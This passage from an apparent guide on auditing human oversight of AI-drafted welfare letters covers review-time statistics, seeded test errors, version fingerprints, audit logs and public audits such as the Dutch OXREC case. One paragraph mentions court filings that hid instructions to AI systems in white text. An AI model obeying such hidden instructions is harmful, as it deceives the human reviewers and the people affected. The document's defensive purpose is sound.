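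Response times are an imperfect measure of how carefully an official reviewed a case, because a short time may mean that the case was simple and a long one that the official was away from the desk. Averages can be especially misleading. If an official approves 28 letters in ten seconds each and leaves two more open for about two and a half hours each, the average is about ten minutes, which is what the office wants, but the median is ten seconds. The office should look at the whole distribution, and at whether the official opened the file.

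An outlier may be the only careful reviewer in the office. In the flagged queue, 17.5% of letters are bad, so an official who changes 15% of the letters is probably doing a better job than colleagues who change 5%. Chance also creates outliers. If four equally good officials each review 300 letters and change 10.5% on average, their individual rates will usually fall between 7% and 14%. Comparing officials also won't reveal a problem if they all approve letters without reading them, because nobody will stand out.

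These indicators are therefore better for choosing whose work to recheck than for judging it. A colleague could review 20 of the same letters without seeing the first official's decisions. A manager could then examine the letters on which the two disagreed.

### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that an office places in the review queue to test whether reviewers find it. Because the office knows the right answer, the result is easier to interpret than an override rate. Airports test baggage screeners this way. Software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then records whether the screener notices.

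*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, involving 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images were also more likely to find the real items, so the planted images are a useful measure.

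But the scores on planted images overstated how well screeners detected real items. Screeners found 79% of the real items and a higher share of the planted ones. Earlier research cited by Buser and colleagues found that screeners considered about a third of such images unrealistic, which can make them easier to spot.

Judging an individual screener takes many test images. About 100 per screener were enough for a rough comparison, as long as the average screener found fewer than 90% of them. For decisions with consequences, such as mandatory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a higher standard of reliability, which required 214 images on average. As scores rose, the differences between screeners shrank, and telling them apart took even more images.

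Seeded errors can also reveal when reviewers are tired. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of airport screeners in which the detection rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes of heavy workload, then fell faster as the shift went on. Reading letters is a different task, but an office could use the same method to find out how many reviews an official can do well in a day.

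Suppose each of the welfare office's four reviewers sees 300 flagged letters and nine seeded ones a month. After three months, the team would have seen 108 seeded letters. If they caught 60%, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. Each reviewer would need about 11 months to see 100 seeded letters, so the office could assess the team long before it could judge individuals.

The errors the office plants to test officials should resemble the mistakes it finds in its random samples, including omissions. If it plants only wrong amounts, officials may score well but still fail to notice that a doctor's letter was left out. Each test letter also needs a convincing file behind it, since an official will recognise a claimant with no history as fake. The mailing system must block every test letter, whatever the official decides.

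### Which version went out

In the opinion piece *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner, describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented cases in an AI-generated draft and prepared a corrected version. The court received the uncorrected draft anyway. A welfare office could make the same mistake if staff corrected a payment date in one window while the mailing system sent an earlier copy.

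Hopkins wants approval tied to a specific version. Software can do this with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the document that changes if anyone alters a single character. The case system stores the fingerprint of the approved letter, and the mailing system blocks any letter with a different one.

An auditor can answer all three audit questions only if the office has kept the right records:

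| Log entry | What an auditor can check |
| --- | --- |
| Input, exactly as the model received it | Whether documents were missing or out of date |
| Model version | Whether earlier tests still apply |
| Trigger, threshold and the letter's score | Whether the letter should have gone to review |
| Reviewer | Whether that person had suitable training and authority |
| Times of opening and decision | Whether there was enough time for a proper review |
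| Change made, with the reason | Whether the reviewer corrected the substance or only the wording |
| Final document and its fingerprint | Whether the approved version went out |

The input entry matters because software can read text in a file that people don't see. Hopkins describes court filings in which someone had hidden instructions to AI systems in tiny white text on a white background, where a reviewer looking at the page would not have noticed them.

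The log also has to include letters that no trigger flagged. Without them, nobody can draw a random sample or work out what a different threshold would have caught. IMDA recommends making records of an agent's failures impossible to delete. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for an audit that combines a year of samples, but keeping health and income records longer calls for strict limits on who can read them.

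### What Britain and Canada ask for

In *Human review*, part of its toolkit for auditing AI, the ICO, the British regulator, expects organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance for errors. They should log each override with its reasons and report test results to senior managers. Reviewers should have suitable qualifications, independence and a manageable caseload, and the organisation needs a way to re-review decisions if it has "one rogue human reviewer".

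The ICO also lists optional measures, including manual reviews when accuracy falls below the accepted level and "mystery shopping", which is similar to seeding errors. In mystery shopping, the organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to test whether reviewers' input is meaningful.

The toolkit sets no numbers, so an office can choose an error tolerance that its test is too small to check. If it accepts an error rate of 0.5% and finds no errors in 100 letters, the rule of three shows that the true rate could still be 3%, six times the tolerance. An auditor can spot this from the test plan alone.

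Canada's peer review happens before a system goes into use. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, a department needs at least one outside expert for systems at impact Levels II and III, and at least two independent reports for Level IV. Reviewers first confirm the impact level. If they find questionnaire answers that would change the assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. This is a good safeguard against the generous scoring the questionnaire allows.

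The Government of Canada suggests giving reviewers the audit trails, performance figures, staff instructions and a description of where people intervene. Their report should state which model version they examined, and the department must publish the report or a plain-language summary before launch. But reviewers do not have to reproduce the system's outputs, and they report before officials have reviewed any live cases. Peer review can show that a department has designed sensible checks, but not that staff will carry them out when they have many cases waiting.

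### What public audits have found

Public audits that test the reviewers as well as the software are hard to find, and the best ones cover older kinds of software. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government* (2022) found that only three of the nine met all the court's basic requirements. A later Dutch inspection looked more closely at how staff used a tool's results.

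The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) examined OXREC, an algorithm that predicts whether suspects and offenders will commit another crime. Probation officers used it about 43,500 times a year and had to give their own final judgement of the risk. The inspectorate found three faults that had been in the software since its introduction in 2018. It estimated that without them, OXREC would have assigned a different risk category in about 21% of cases, usually a higher one. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that one fault had swapped the formulas for suspects and convicted people.

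The faults in OXREC went unnoticed for about seven years, even though officers' judgements differed from it in 22% of cases. The 78% agreement rate was close to the 82% for a separate set of tools used for sex offenders, in which the inspectorate found no software faults, so nobody could have used these rates to identify the faulty tool.

An officer who sees one plausible score at a time is unlikely to notice a swapped formula. Checking the software's scores for a few invented cases against the published formula would probably have exposed the error, but the inspectorate found that the probation service had too few software tests. It also found that staff had received little explanation of how OXREC worked, and that a training podcast had compared their judgement to tossing a coin. The software showed them OXREC's score immediately before asking for their final judgement.

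The inspectorate could not establish what officers would have decided without the score. If officers had recorded a judgement before seeing the score, an auditor could have compared the two. The justice ministry's Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen (2026) announced a pause in OXREC's use and named checks by colleagues as one possible safeguard in the meantime. It intends to bring the tool back once the service has made all the improvements.

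*What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), by Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, follows a single case through several failed reviews. In October 2023, a computer cancelled the temporary visa of a man identified as Mr D. One division of a tribunal had already decided his case in his favour, so another division had no jurisdiction over it. Staff had recorded the lack of jurisdiction but not the reason, and the software treated the incomplete entry as grounds for cancellation.

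Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision, but staff still rejected two applications for a new visa and told Mr D to stop making new complaints about the matter. His employer had suspended him, and the family had no income for over two months. Staff handled his case several times but checked whether each new application was valid, not whether the cancellation was lawful. The department would have scored well on an audit that counted human contacts.

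In the UK, Tuckett found weaknesses in the oversight of the technical specialists who check asylum decisions. Senior caseworkers are supposed to assess the specialists' work, but in several units they were not doing so. Of the assessments on decisions that did take place in the year to October 2025, only 38% were satisfactory. The inspectors also calculated that 54% of asylum decisions met the quality standard, but they could not reconcile this with the Home Office's figure of 62% for the same period.

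The asylum AI tools have had less outside scrutiny. When an MP asked in March 2026 whether anyone had independently audited them or planned to, Norris described staff training, user testing, evaluations of the pilots and a feedback inbox. Open Rights Group calls the oversight "internal and reactive", and the inbox can collect only the errors that caseworkers notice.

### When the model or the threshold changes

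An audit result applies to the system the auditors tested. If the welfare office replaces its model in July, it can no longer combine the samples from January to June with later ones, because the new model may make different errors. Results on how well reviewers catch errors can become outdated too. If the new model gets more amounts right but leaves out more documents, reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors than before, even though they work just as carefully.

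IMDA recommends defining in advance which events start a change review, such as model updates, changes in the type of work, signs of worse performance and new legal requirements. A review triggered by new legal requirements could have helped Australia's job seekers. Before switching models, the welfare office could test the new one on old cases with known correct answers. It should then start a new random sample of unflagged letters.

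Changing the detector's threshold can do as much damage as changing the model, and it is more tempting when the review queue grows. Suppose the office raises the threshold so that the detector flags 800 letters instead of 1,200. If the 400 letters that now skip review contain 40 serious errors, missed cases rise from 90 to 130 a month.

The office's indicators would improve. The queue would shrink by a third, and the share of flagged letters with errors would rise from 17.5% to 21%. If reviewers still caught 60% of errors, the override rate would rise from 10.5% to about 13%. The usual random sample would hardly show the change, since 300 unflagged letters would include about four with errors instead of three.

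The office should check a sample of the 400 letters between the old and new thresholds before it raises the threshold, while officials are still reviewing those letters. Checking 100 of them would take 17 hours and turn up about ten serious errors if the checker found them all.

Tuckett gives reason to expect such pressure, although the inspection covered asylum casework in general, not AI thresholds. The Home Office raised its productivity targets in July 2025, when none of its main decision-making units was meeting its quality target. It also planned to apply the label "correct decisions with errors" to some decisions it had previously classed as unsatisfactory. Inspectors warned that this could increase the share of lower-quality decisions counted as correct.

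The manager who has to clear the queue should therefore not be able to change the threshold alone. Someone outside that team should approve the change after seeing estimates of both the time saved and the added errors. In the welfare office, the higher threshold would free about 67 hours a month and result in 24 more seriously wrong letters to claimants.
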